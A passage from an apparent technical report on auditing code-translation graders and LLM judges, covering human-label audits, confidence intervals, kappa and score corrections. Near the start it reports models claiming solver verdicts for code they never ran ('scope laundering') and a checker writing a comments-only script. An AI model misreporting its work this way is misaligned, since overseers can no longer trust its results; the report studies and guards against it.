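Contracts are harder to translate into logic than arithmetic problems. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), five models translated clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, along with statements that might follow from them, into code for the Z3 solver. The translations again included invented premises. For a clause that obliges the parties to return materials on request, one translation added permissions and obligations that the clause doesn't mention.

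Much of the code also failed. The models could see the error messages and had three rounds to fix it. After that, none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs were still invalid, but 28.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's were.

Even if such programs get their own label, someone still has to decide how to score them. Discarding them biases the score, because muddled solutions are presumably the hardest to turn into working code, and many muddled solutions are wrong. The best option is to report the score twice, once counting all of these programs as logical errors and once counting none of them as logical errors.

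Retries also need a limit, because each one gives the translator another chance to repair the solution it is translating. A builder can keep every version of the program and compare the numbers and operations before and after each fix. Adding a missing bracket should change neither. If `5 + 8` has become `5 * 5 + 8`, the fix changed the calculation as well as the syntax.

In the most worrying result from Wang and colleagues' study, models reported solver results for code they never ran. Wang and colleagues also gave each model the logical formulas and asked it to classify the statement by running the solver. Models often answered that the statement followed from the clause, or contradicted it, when actually running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for reasoning informally and presenting the result as the solver's. The rate ranged from 15.3% of cases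 for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5 72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid programs are excluded. Cases were identified by comparing the model's answer with a real run, so those where the model correctly guessed the solver's answer would not be counted.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because for all five models these informal verdicts agreed with the human labels more often than the solver's did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% with informal verdicts and 74.5% with the solver. A builder choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the system whose verdicts did not reliably depend on the solver.

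The remedy is to have separate software run the saved program, record the code, output, exit status and time, and work out the verdict from the recorded output. The translator then cannot report a result itself. Anyone can later rerun a sample of the stored programs and compare the results with the log. The software should also flag in the log any program that finishes without computing anything, such as the comments-only script that Gao and colleagues' physics checker wrote.

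### Right outputs from unsound reasoning

A program can return the reference answer without using a method that justifies it. *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) examines programs that five models wrote to solve mathematics problems and sorts them into six classes. Programs in three of the classes use recognizable mathematics, through library calls, basic operations or an algorithm written from scratch. Programs in the other three try every possible value, combine incoherent steps, or simply return an answer.

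On grade-school problems, the last three classes ranged from 7% of programs for Qwen2.5 7B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these programs gave right answers. Llama's programs that just returned a number were right 57.5% of the time, compared with 35.7% for those that called a mathematical library. On harder competition problems, the figures for another open model, StarCoder2 15B, were 46.1% and 10%. The models are old and some of the classes are small, so the exact figures matter little today, but a current model knows far more answers and would presumably be right more often when it returned a bare number.

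Trying every value is a valid proof if the list of values is complete, so Al-Khalili and colleagues seem too harsh in treating exhaustive search as ungrounded. The objection to using it in a grader is that the program doesn't represent the solution unless the solver also searched.

Their labelling method is worth copying because annotators often disagreed when they labelled whole programs, but agreed on 93% of lines in a sample of 50 programs when they labelled each line instead. One of the labels marks lines where the model has written the result of a calculation instead of code to compute it, such as `x = 6` with a comment that this is the least common multiple of 3 and 2. A simple classifier that only counts features such as loops, function calls and unused variables matched the human labels for 81% of programs, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge. The test set had 90 programs,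 so the difference is only about seven, but the classifier did at least as well as the language model.

Sometimes the translation is faithful and the solution itself is unsound. Judy's problem happens to contain the number 15 twice, once for students and once for dollars. Suppose a solver finds the 33 classes, then multiplies by the square of the class size. The answer is right, but only because the price equals the class size. Changing the inputs exposes this:

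```python
def solver(weekday=5, saturday=8, size=15, price=15):
    classes = weekday * 5 + saturday
    return classes * size ** 2

print(solver())             # prints 7425, the right answer
print(solver(price=20))     # prints 7425, but should print 9900
```

For this to work, the translator has to write a function with inputs, which the GSM-Ranges prompt forbids. The grader also needs the right answer for the new numbers, which a problem template can supply. The grader should change one input at a time and avoid values that coincide. The same test catches code that just returns the answer, and most copied constants, because the output doesn't change when it should. It can't catch repair, because the repaired version of Solution B gives the right answer for any numbers even though the original solution contains an error.

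### Why two translators can share a mistake

An obvious safeguard is to translate each solution twice and compare the outputs. Kim and colleagues found that one run translated a premise beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly" as a claim about at least one person, while another translated it as a claim about everyone. When two translations conflict, either one is wrong or the wording is ambiguous, so a person should check.

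Agreement between two translators is much weaker evidence. Suppose each repairs 19% of wrong steps, the share of unfaithful translations in Guo and colleagues' course. If they did so independently, both would repair the same wrong step about 3.5% of the time. If they always repaired the same steps, that figure would be 19%, and comparing their translations would catch none of the repairs.

The true figure is probably closer to the second than a builder would hope. Language models learn from similar collections of mostly correct mathematics, so they make similar predictions about what comes next. All seven models that Gui and colleagues tested tended to restore the original text. The two translators also read the same solution, so both get clues such as Solution B's "every weekday".

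Two translators also tend to make the same repair because a flawed solution usually has one obvious correction, regardless of how the translators were trained. If both repair Solution B, both will print 7425. They will seldom make the same random mistake, because there are countless ways to get a program wrong. Comparing their outputs therefore detects misread numbers well but often misses repairs.

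Giving the translators different information should help more than just using two models. One can see the problem and the other only the solution, or one can write Python while the other writes a formula. To measure what the second translator adds, the builder counts how often both programs undo the planted error in the same copy. That rate is the share of repairs that comparing the programs will miss.

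The rarer bad translations are, the more of a checker's alarms are false. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests translations of mathematical statements into Lean, used GPT-5.2 to check the work of newer models. GPT-5.2 rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5, but a two-stage review classed only one and three of these, respectively, as real errors. Opus 5.5 ran the first stage of the review, so it was reviewing some of its own translations. Even so, the high share of false alarms is what we would expect if bad translations were rare. If a checker catches 90% of bad translations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, 79% of its alarms are real when 30% of translations are bad, but only 8% are real when 1% are bad.

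If the same checker were run on all of Guo and colleagues' data, about one alarm in seven would be real on the students' correct steps, compared with about two in three on their wrong steps. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the wrong steps.

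## Checking the grader against human labels

Builders can use tests for particular failures to find out what to fix. To find out how often the grader's verdicts are wrong, people have to label a sample of the solutions it graded. Few translation graders have been checked this way, and the published checks measure different things.

### What 197 right out of 200 supports

Shrestha and colleagues drew 200 responses at random from their nine solvers and six levels and classified each one by hand. The grader had labelled 197 (98.5%) correctly. They also gathered 50 responses with miscopied numbers, and GPT-4o's code had corrected all 50.

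Another sample would have given slightly different figures. A 95% Wilson interval shows how different the true rate could be. It contains every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error for a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *p* gives this function:

```python
from math import sqrt

def wilson(right, n, z=1.96):
    p = right / n
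    centre = p + z**2 / (2*n)
    margin = z * sqrt(p*(1 - p)/n + z**2 / (4*n**2))
    scale = 1 + z**2 / n
    return (centre - margin) / scale, (centre + margin) / scale

wilson(197, 200)     # 0.957 to 0.995
wilson(50, 50)       # 0.929 to 1
```

The grader's true accuracy on such responses is therefore probably between 95.7% and 99.5%. Despite the perfect score on miscopied numbers, a failure rate near 6% is hard to rule out, because at that rate GPT-4o would still correct 50 in a row about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Shrestha and colleagues also don't say how they found the 50. Their random samples had turned up only nine in 2,700 responses, so they presumably searched for them deliberately, and the most conspicuous slips are the easiest to find.

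The paper doesn't report whether the three mislabelled responses were logical or non-logical errors. Only wrong answers get translated, so all 200 responses were presumably wrong. Going by the published error rates, about 94 would have been logical errors and 106 non-logical. If all three were logical errors that the translation repaired, the grader mislabelled about 3% of logical errors (interval 1–9%). If all three were non-logical errors that it labelled as logical, it mislabelled about 3% of non-logical errors (interval 1–8%).

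The hand check is precise enough to support some of the paper's findings but not others. Gemma's logical errors rose by 14 percentage points between the lowest level and the highest. The grader would have had to mislabel more than a quarter of Gemma's slips as logical errors to produce that rise, which the hand check rules out. Llama's logical errors rose by only five points, while its slips rose from 2% of solutions to 69%. Mislabelling about 7% of those slips would account for Llama's whole rise, and the hand check can't rule out that rate.

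A random sample also contains few responses from the solvers that made few mistakes. GPT-4o would have contributed about five of the 200, and about 14 would have come from the level with the original number sizes, across all solvers. The sample included nothing from o3-mini, which gave only 33 wrong answers in 600, few enough for someone to read them all.

Shrestha and colleagues don't report how many people did the labelling, how often they agreed, or whether they had seen the grader's verdict or GPT-4o's code. With only three mistakes in the sample, two or three wrong labels could double the error rate or reduce it to zero.

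A correct label also doesn't require a faithful translation. Solution B gets the label "logical error" if its program returns anything other than 7425, even if the program is nonsense. So 197 correct labels could come from fewer than 197 faithful programs. This makes the figure hard to compare with Yang and colleagues' lower figure, which counts faithful rewritings instead of correct labels.

### How 90% accuracy can be worthless

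The grader labelled 30 of o3-mini's 33 wrong answers as logical errors and three as non-logical. If those labels are right, a program that always printed "logical error" would be 91% accurate on these answers.

Suppose people label 100 wrong answers and find 90 logical errors and 10 slips. The table compares that program with a grader that labels 90% of each kind correctly.

| People's label | Cases | Lazy program gets right | Real grader gets right |
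|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Non-logical | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 90% |
| κ | | 0 | 0.59 |

The last row gives Cohen's kappa, or κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. People label 90% of the cases logical and the real grader labels 82% logical, so *p*ₑ is 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18, or 0.756. That gives κ = (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59. For the lazy program, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.90, so κ is zero.

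Kappa, however, depends on the mix of cases. The same real grader would have a κ of 0.80 on a sample with 50 errors of each kind, although it would be no better at recognizing either kind. κ values from different collections of solutions are therefore not directly comparable, and they cannot replace the table of counts.

### Grading students' descriptions of code

The largest check of a grader that runs translated code comes from computing education. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Code Generation as an Autograding Mechanism*, Smith and Zilles (2024) tested their grader, which has GPT-4 turn a student's description of some code back into code. They used 6,380 descriptions that students had written for 42 questions on past exams in an introductory Python course. Two trained teaching assistants had marked each description independently and then settled their differences. The assistants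 did this as part of ordinary exam grading, so GPT-4's output can't have influenced them.

GPT-4 may write a different program each time it reads the same description, so Smith and Zilles tried three schemes:

- **Single response.** GPT-4 writes one program at temperature 0, and the student passes if it passes every unit test.
- **Best of five.** GPT-4 writes five programs at temperature 0.5, and the student passes if at least one of them passes every test.
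- **Majority vote.** GPT-4 writes five programs at temperature 0.5, and the student passes if at least three of them do.

Agreement with the teaching assistants, measured by κ, was moderate and nearly the same for all three schemes. Yet best of five and majority vote treat borderline descriptions very differently. If a description leads to a working program 30% of the time, best of five passes it 83% of the time and majority vote only 16%. If many descriptions had been like that, the two schemes would probably have agreed with the teaching assistants to different degrees. So GPT-4's randomness was probably not the main reason for the disagreements.

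Most of the disagreements came from the grader's leniency, much of which arose because the marking rubric required more than correctness. The teaching assistants also required a description to be unambiguous and to give the purpose of the code instead of going through it line by line. For example, a question might show a function that returns `x % 2 == 0`. "Determines if x is even" meets the rubric. "Determines if x mod 2 equals 0" fails because it restates the code without giving its purpose, but GPT-4 turns both descriptions into working functions. The problem was worst with code of one or two lines, which students can most easily restate instead of explaining.

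In such cases GPT-4 translated the description faithfully and the tests gave the right result, but the rubric included a requirement that no unit test can check. The moderate κ therefore understates how well the grader judges whether a description is correct, though it is the right measure for an instructor who wants the whole rubric applied. The same mismatch would arise in mathematics if the labellers deducted marks for missing justifications and the grader only compared numbers.

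In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2024) used the method in a programming course with 889 students and sorted 1,600 of the students' descriptions by how well they conveyed what the code did. Descriptions that contained misconceptions almost always produced code that failed the tests, so the language model seldom corrected the misconceptions.

That result is better than the repair rates for mathematical proofs would suggest, probably because a wrong description of a function usually describes another function correctly. In one task, the function returned the position of the last zero in a list. If a student writes "first zero", nothing in the sentence suggests that it should say "last". Solution B, by contrast, includes the phrase "every weekday", which points to the missing multiplication.

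Denny and colleagues also found signs that the grader was sometimes too strict. Complete, accurate descriptions that went through the code piece by piece passed only somewhat more often than they failed. The researchers suggest that these descriptions contained small ambiguities that a person would overlook, but that led the model to write a plausible wrong program. A grader can therefore be too lenient on one part of a rubric and too strict on another, and a single agreement figure would hide both problems.

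Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, tried to automate the part of the rubric that unit tests miss. They had GPT-4o match each phrase of a description to the lines of code it described. A description that splits into many phrases, each matched to its own line, is probably reciting the code line by line. Their first version counted any description with more than one phrase as a recital, and it agreed only weakly with human labels (κ = 0.30). GPT-4o had been treating the mention of a function's name and inputs as a separate phrase. Once they ignored those phrases, κ rose to 0.61. Two people who labelled the same descriptions agreed more closely, with κ of 0.80 and 0.83 on two of the questions. Smith and colleagues found the fault and measured the improvement on the same labelled descriptions, so agreement on new ones could be somewhat lower.

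Simpler graders do about as well on this task. *Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared several on 3,064 responses to 17 questions and found most of the useful ones 86–88% accurate, with the code-generation grader slightly more lenient. Students who tried the graders liked that one best, perhaps because they could see the code it produced or because it was lenient, so their preference is not evidence of accuracy. In *You Don't Need a Data Center*, Jiang and Fowler (2026) gave open models three correct and three incorrect examples per question and had them grade 620 responses. Several matched GPT-4o's accuracy. A builder who already has human labels should therefore test an LLM judge on them too, since it may be accurate enough without translating responses into code.

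### Inspecting every step of a proof

People can check the translations rather than the verdicts, by comparing each piece of code with the solution. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, published in May 2026, includes a small inspection of this kind. The paper is about loop invariants, statements that stay true before and after every pass through a program's loop. A model proposes invariants, and if a verification tool rejects them, the model writes a prose proof of the condition that failed. A separate session of the same model then translates each step of the proof into logical implications, and the Z3 solver tests them. A failed implication shows the model where its reasoning went wrong.

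The researchers picked ten GPT-4.1 runs at random and read every translated step. They judged 90 of the 108 steps faithful (83.3%, Wilson interval 75–89%). The share ranged from 9 of 14 steps in the worst run to every step in the best two, which is about as much variation as chance would produce.

Only those two of the ten runs had no unfaithful step. In the other eight, a grader that passes a solution when every step passes would have relied on at least one unfaithful translation. With 83% of steps faithful and 11 steps in a solution, we would expect every step to be faithful only about 13% of the time.

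The researchers traced most of the errors to missing context, case analysis, and the difference between programming and mathematics. In case analysis, where the proof only announced that it would treat *x* > 4 and *x* ≤ 4 separately, GPT-4.1 sometimes added the conclusion of the whole proof to the definition of each case. As an example of the last cause, GPT-4.1 sometimes translated the instruction to increase *x* by one as the equation *x* = *x* + 1, which can never be true, although the prompt warned against this.

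The inspection doesn't divide the 18 bad translations into those that raised false alarms and those that hid real errors. This matters little for this system, because the verification tool has to accept the final invariants, so a mistranslated step only wastes time. A translation grader usually has no such tool, so its bad translations directly affect its verdicts.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

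Human labels are expensive, but educational testing offers several statistics that don't need them. The best known is probably KR-20, which is high when responses that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others. Computing it requires only the grader's verdicts, and a high value seems to indicate a reliable grader.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, does not measure a judge's accuracy. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts, and controlled which facts each answer contained, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were readable. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, almost the same value even though Haiku got 4.7% of the verdicts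 wrong.

The two values are close partly by coincidence, as Zhu says, but the underlying problem is general. KR-20 measures how verdicts vary between responses and between checklist items. Because the same judge gives every verdict, KR-20 cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between the responses. When Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7% and changed only how much the responses varied in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In another comparison, judges with error rates of 10% and 20% both had a KR-20 of about 0.45, because the second judge marked a more varied set of responses.

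Running the grader several times has a similar limit, because agreement between runs measures only how much the model's random choices affect the verdict. Zhu recommends rewording the judge's instructions instead, which at least tests whether verdicts depend on the wording. A builder can do the same with a translation prompt. If "replicate the logic" and "copy the steps exactly" lead to different verdicts on the same solution, at least one verdict is wrong.

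Zhu learned much more from comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones than from KR-20. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and someone could rewrite those five. Haiku would probably make more errors on ordinary answers, because Zhu's answers repeat the checklist sentences word for word, which makes them easier to mark.

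With a pass mark of five facts, Haiku made the right decision on 92.8% of the answers for which it returned readable verdicts. The figure falls to 79.5% if its 30 unreadable outputs count as errors. In an audit of a translation grader, the accuracy figure similarly depends on whether programs that crash count as errors.

### How to audit a translation grader

An audit begins with written definitions of the labels. Shrestha and colleagues' definitions are a good start, but the builder still has to decide how to handle a solution that breaks off midway, or one that gives only "20 weekday classes" with no working. Labellers also need a "can't tell" option, because forcing a choice on an ambiguous solution produces meaningless labels. Any other faults they record, such as missing explanations, should be kept separate so that the comparison covers only what the grader is meant to measure.

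A purely random sample will contain mostly solutions with the most common verdict and from the weakest solvers, as it did for GSM-Ranges. The builder should instead draw a set number of solutions from each combination of verdict, solver and difficulty. The sample should include some solutions that passed because their final answers were right, so that the audit can show how often correct answers come from bad reasoning. The solutions should also cover many different problems, since 50 variants of one problem tend to cause the same mistake 50 times. For the same reason, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems rather than single solutions, as Zhu's do.

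The sample size depends on how precisely the error rate must be estimated. If the grader gets 5 of 100 solutions in a group wrong, the Wilson interval for its error rate is 2–11%. If it gets 20 of 400 wrong, the interval is 3–8%.

Labellers should see the problem, the solution and the reference answer, but not the grader's verdict or the translated code. A labeller who has just read `5 * 5 + 8` may well remember Solution B getting that step right. After recording a label, they can look at the code and judge whether it does what the solution says. The label and this judgement together show which verdicts are right by luck. Labellers also need a calculator, because a slip in the product of two long numbers is hard to spot by eye.

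Two people should independently label every solution, or at least a good part of the sample. Denny and colleagues had two researchers label the same descriptions for two of their eight questions. The researchers reached a κ of 0.79, then divided the descriptions for the other six questions between them. The builder should report the agreement measured before the labellers discuss their differences. If it is low, the label definitions are probably unclear, and comparing the grader with those labels won't show much until someone rewrites the definitions.

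The audit should also include solutions with planted errors, whose correct labels are known. The builder can mix some of them into the labellers' pile to measure how often people miss errors, which can't be measured with natural solutions alone. Results on planted errors should be reported separately, because these errors don't occur at the natural rate.

The results belong in a full confusion table, which gives the count for every combination of human label and grader's verdict. When the sample contains a set number of each verdict, the counts need scaling up before anyone calculates error rates from them. Suppose a grader has labelled 10,000 wrong answers, and people check 100 of each verdict:

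| Grader's verdict | Solutions | Checked | People say logical | People say non-logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 9,000 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Non-logical | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Each solution checked in the table's first row stands for 90 solutions, and each one in the second row stands for 10. After scaling the counts accordingly, the grader recognizes 8,550 of 8,750 logical errors (98%) but only 800 of 1,250 non-logical ones (64%). These percentages are its sensitivity and specificity for logical errors, which a builder also needs in order to correct the scores that the grader reports. The unscaled counts, 95 of 115 logical errors (83%) and 80 of 85 non-logical ones (94%), wrongly suggest that the grader is better at recognizing non-logical errors.

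An audit applies only to the translator, prompt and solvers it covered. Shrestha and colleagues' 98.5% figure is for GPT-4o reading solutions from models of 2024 or earlier, and it should not be quoted for a newer translator or a stronger solver. The kind of answer also matters. *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) examined whether the code-generation method still works, with GPT-4o as the translator, when students write in Indic languages.

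A repeat audit takes less work than the first if the builder keeps the labelled solutions. The builder can test a new translator or prompt on the old set immediately, because the human labels describe the solutions and stay valid. A new solver makes new kinds of mistakes, so its solutions need fresh labels. Anyone who adjusts the prompt to fix errors found in the audit should set aside some labelled solutions beforehand and use them only for the final measurement.

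## Correcting reported scores for the grader's errors

If an audit has measured how often a grader mislabels each kind of error, a builder can use those rates to estimate the true score from the reported one. The studies of this correction tested LLM judges rather than translation graders. Their formulas also apply to translation graders, because they use only the verdicts and the human labels, but their measured error rates do not.

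### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a grader has sorted a solver's wrong answers into logical and non-logical errors, and θ is the true share of logical errors. The answers it labels "logical" are the logical errors it recognizes plus the slips it mislabels:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

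true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader labels 40% of wrong answers as logical errors, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.35 / 0.92, or 38%. To check this, take 1,000 wrong answers, of which 380 are logical errors. The grader correctly labels about 369 of them and mislabels 31 of the 620 slips, so it reports about 400 logical errors, or 40%.

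The raw rate is too high here because there are more slips than logical errors to mislabel. With the same grader, it would be too low if more than 62.5% of the wrong answers were logical errors. The correction can also give an impossible result, such as turning an observed rate of 3% into −2%. That would mean either that the specificity is higher than 0.95 for these solutions or that the sample was unlucky.

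The audit only estimates sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected rate needs an interval that reflects that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt one from veterinary statistics. The variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate among *n* graded solutions, *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ true logical errors, and *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ true slips. The three terms in the square brackets come from the graded solutions, the specificity and the sensitivity. The full method also adds a success and a failure to each calibration count, makes a similar adjustment to *p*, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly, all of which help with small samples:

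```python
from math import sqrt

def corrected(p, n, q1, m1, q0, m0, z=1.96):
    p, n = (n*p + z**2/2) / (n + z**2), n + z**2
    q1, m1 = (m1*q1 + 1) / (m1 + 2), m1 + 2
    q0, m0 = (m0*q0 + 1) / (m0 + 2), m0 + 2
    J = q0 + q1 - 1
    rate = (p + q0 - 1) / J
    v0, v1 = q0*(1 - q0)/m0, q1*(1 - q1)/m1
    shift = 2*z**2 * (rate*v1 - (1 - rate)*v0)
    margin = z * sqrt(p*(1 - p)/n + (1 - rate)**2*v0 + rate**2*v1) / J
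    return rate + shift - margin, rate + shift + margin

corrected(0.40, 5000, 0.97, 100, 0.95, 100)     # 0.339 to 0.415
```

With 5,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 errors of each kind, the interval runs from 33.9% to 41.5%. An interval that ignored the grader's mistakes would run from 38.6% to 41.4% and exclude the corrected estimate of 38%. Grading an unlimited number of solutions would shrink the margin only from 3.8 points to 3.5, because about two thirds of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity. Labelling more slips would help more than grading more solutions. By Lee and colleagues' rule, the best split of 200 labels would be about 130 slips and 70 logical errors, though this narrows the interval by only about 4%.

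In their simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The formula assumes that solutions are independent, so its intervals would be too narrow for GSM-Ranges, which has many variants of each question.

### Could mislabelled slips explain the rise in GSM-Ranges?

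Slips became far more common as the numbers in GSM-Ranges grew, so mislabelled slips could account for some of the rise in logical errors. This report's own calculation, below, gives the share of slips the grader would have to mislabel as logical errors to produce each solver's whole rise.

Suppose the true rate of logical errors is *L* at every level, the true rate of slips is *N*₁ at level 1 and *N*₆ at level 6, and the grader labels a fraction *f* of slips as logical errors. Assume for now that it never misses a logical error. The observed logical rate is then *L* + *fN*₁ at level 1 and *L* + *fN*₆ at level 6, a rise of *f*(*N*₆ − *N*₁). Mislabelling doesn't change the total number of errors, which rises by *N*₆ − *N*₁. Dividing one by the other gives

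*f* = rise in observed logical errors / rise in all errors

The table applies this to the rates that Shrestha and colleagues published. It omits GPT-4o, whose logical errors hardly rose.

| Solver | Rise in logical errors (points) | Rise in all errors (points) | *f* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.2 | 47.8 | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 42.7 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.9 | 20.9 | 23% |
| WizardMath 7B | 11.0 | 49.4 | 22% |
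| Mathstral 7B | 5.8 | 31.4 | 18% |
| Phi 3 Mini | 4.5 | 32.0 | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 41.9 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 71.8 | 7% |

The hand check is consistent with an *f* of up to about 8%. A value that high could explain all of Llama's rise but not all of Gemma's, so Gemma's rise is the safer finding. If all three mistakes were mislabelled slips, the most likely value of *f* would be 3%. At that value, the Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce Llama's rise from 4.9 points to 2.8 and Gemma's from 14.2 to 13.2.

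The assumption that the grader never misses a logical error matters less than it seems to. If the grader misses the same share at levels 1 and 6, the missed errors cancel and *f* doesn't change. The worst case is a grader that misses many at level 1 and none at level 6. But any logical errors it missed at level 1 would be among those it labelled as slips, which it found in only 3.6% of Gemma's solutions and 1.9% of Llama's. Even if all of these were logical errors, Gemma's rise would still require an *f* of 22%, and Llama's 4%.

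A bigger weakness is that the 8% limit is an average over all nine solvers, so the grader could still have particular trouble with Gemma's slips. If only Gemma's rise in logical errors were an artefact, a random sample of 200 wrong answers would contain about five mislabelled slips, and three or fewer would appear about a quarter of the time. The hand check therefore can't rule out a problem specific to Gemma. If all eight rises were artefacts, the sample would contain about 22 mislabelled slips, which the check does rule out. The general finding that logical errors rise with larger numbers is therefore safer than the figure for any one solver.

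### Why comparing solvers is harder

If a grader has the same error rates for two solvers, its mistakes shrink the difference between them but don't reverse it. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show that the observed difference equals the true one multiplied by Youden's *J*:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

*J* is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The grader in the first example has a *J* of 0.92, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 9.2.

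*J* is also a better guide than accuracy for choosing between graders. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for rule violations in a set where only 8.3% of responses contain one. The first has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the second 0.57 and 0.92. The second is more accurate, 90% to 85%, because nearly all the responses contain no violation, but its *J* is 0.49, against 0.61 for the first. In their simulations, the judge with the highest *J* was also the best at ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the most accurate judge.

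These results assume that the grader's error rates are the same for every solver. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that GPT-4, as a judge, favours models from its own provider, a bias that more data would not remove. A translation grader's error rates could also differ between solvers, because some restate the problem more often or write less clearly. Yang and colleagues' translator did worst on the weakest solver's reasoning errors.

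Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader that agrees with people on a share *r* of cases can still misstate a score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. At 98.5% agreement, the logical share of one solver's wrong answers could be reported 1.5 points too high and another's 1.5 points too low. Without further information, only a reported difference of more than 3 points would reliably show which solver's share is higher.

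### When a shared correction makes the comparison worse

Measuring a grader's sensitivity and specificity on one solver and reusing them for the next saves money on labelling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the rates differ between solvers.

In the simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. Fiedler first varied the judge's *J* while keeping it 0.05 higher for the better model. Even with that small gap, the intervals from a shared correction missed the true difference too often, and more so as *J* fell. Fiedler then fixed *J* at 0.3 for the weaker model and varied the gap. At a gap of 0.3, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw verdicts were.

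The same thing happened with real solutions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. The shared correction applied the error rates measured on Qwen's solutions to both models, as someone might when adding a new model to an existing ranking. The separate correction used rates measured on each model's own solutions, so it needed twice as many labels. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

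| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it far behind, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

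The raw difference between the models already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction magnified the error. When two models share a specificity, it cancels out of the difference between their corrected scores, so the correction only divides the raw difference by *J*. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. A shared correction with a positive *J* therefore cannot fix a wrong sign. The separate correction avoided a confident mistake, but with Mistral Large its interval for biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful.

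Fiedler also derives how far off a shared correction will be for model A when the rates come from model B:

error = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / *J*

Here θ is A's true accuracy, both differences are A's rate minus B's, and *J* is measured on B. For Gemma 3 in biology with Mistral Large, this gives −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual error of −52.

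Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* between models and its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, a shared correction isn't defensible. An interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still indicated a difference between two models that were practically tied.

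The formula also suggests that relying on the difference in *J* can miss large errors. If the judge's sensitivity is 10 points higher for A and its specificity 10 points lower, *J* is the same for both models, but the error is 10 points divided by *J*. In Fiedler's engineering results, which come close to this case, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction turned a true difference of 1.2 points into 20.8. Builders should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as comparing *J*.

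### Prediction-powered inference

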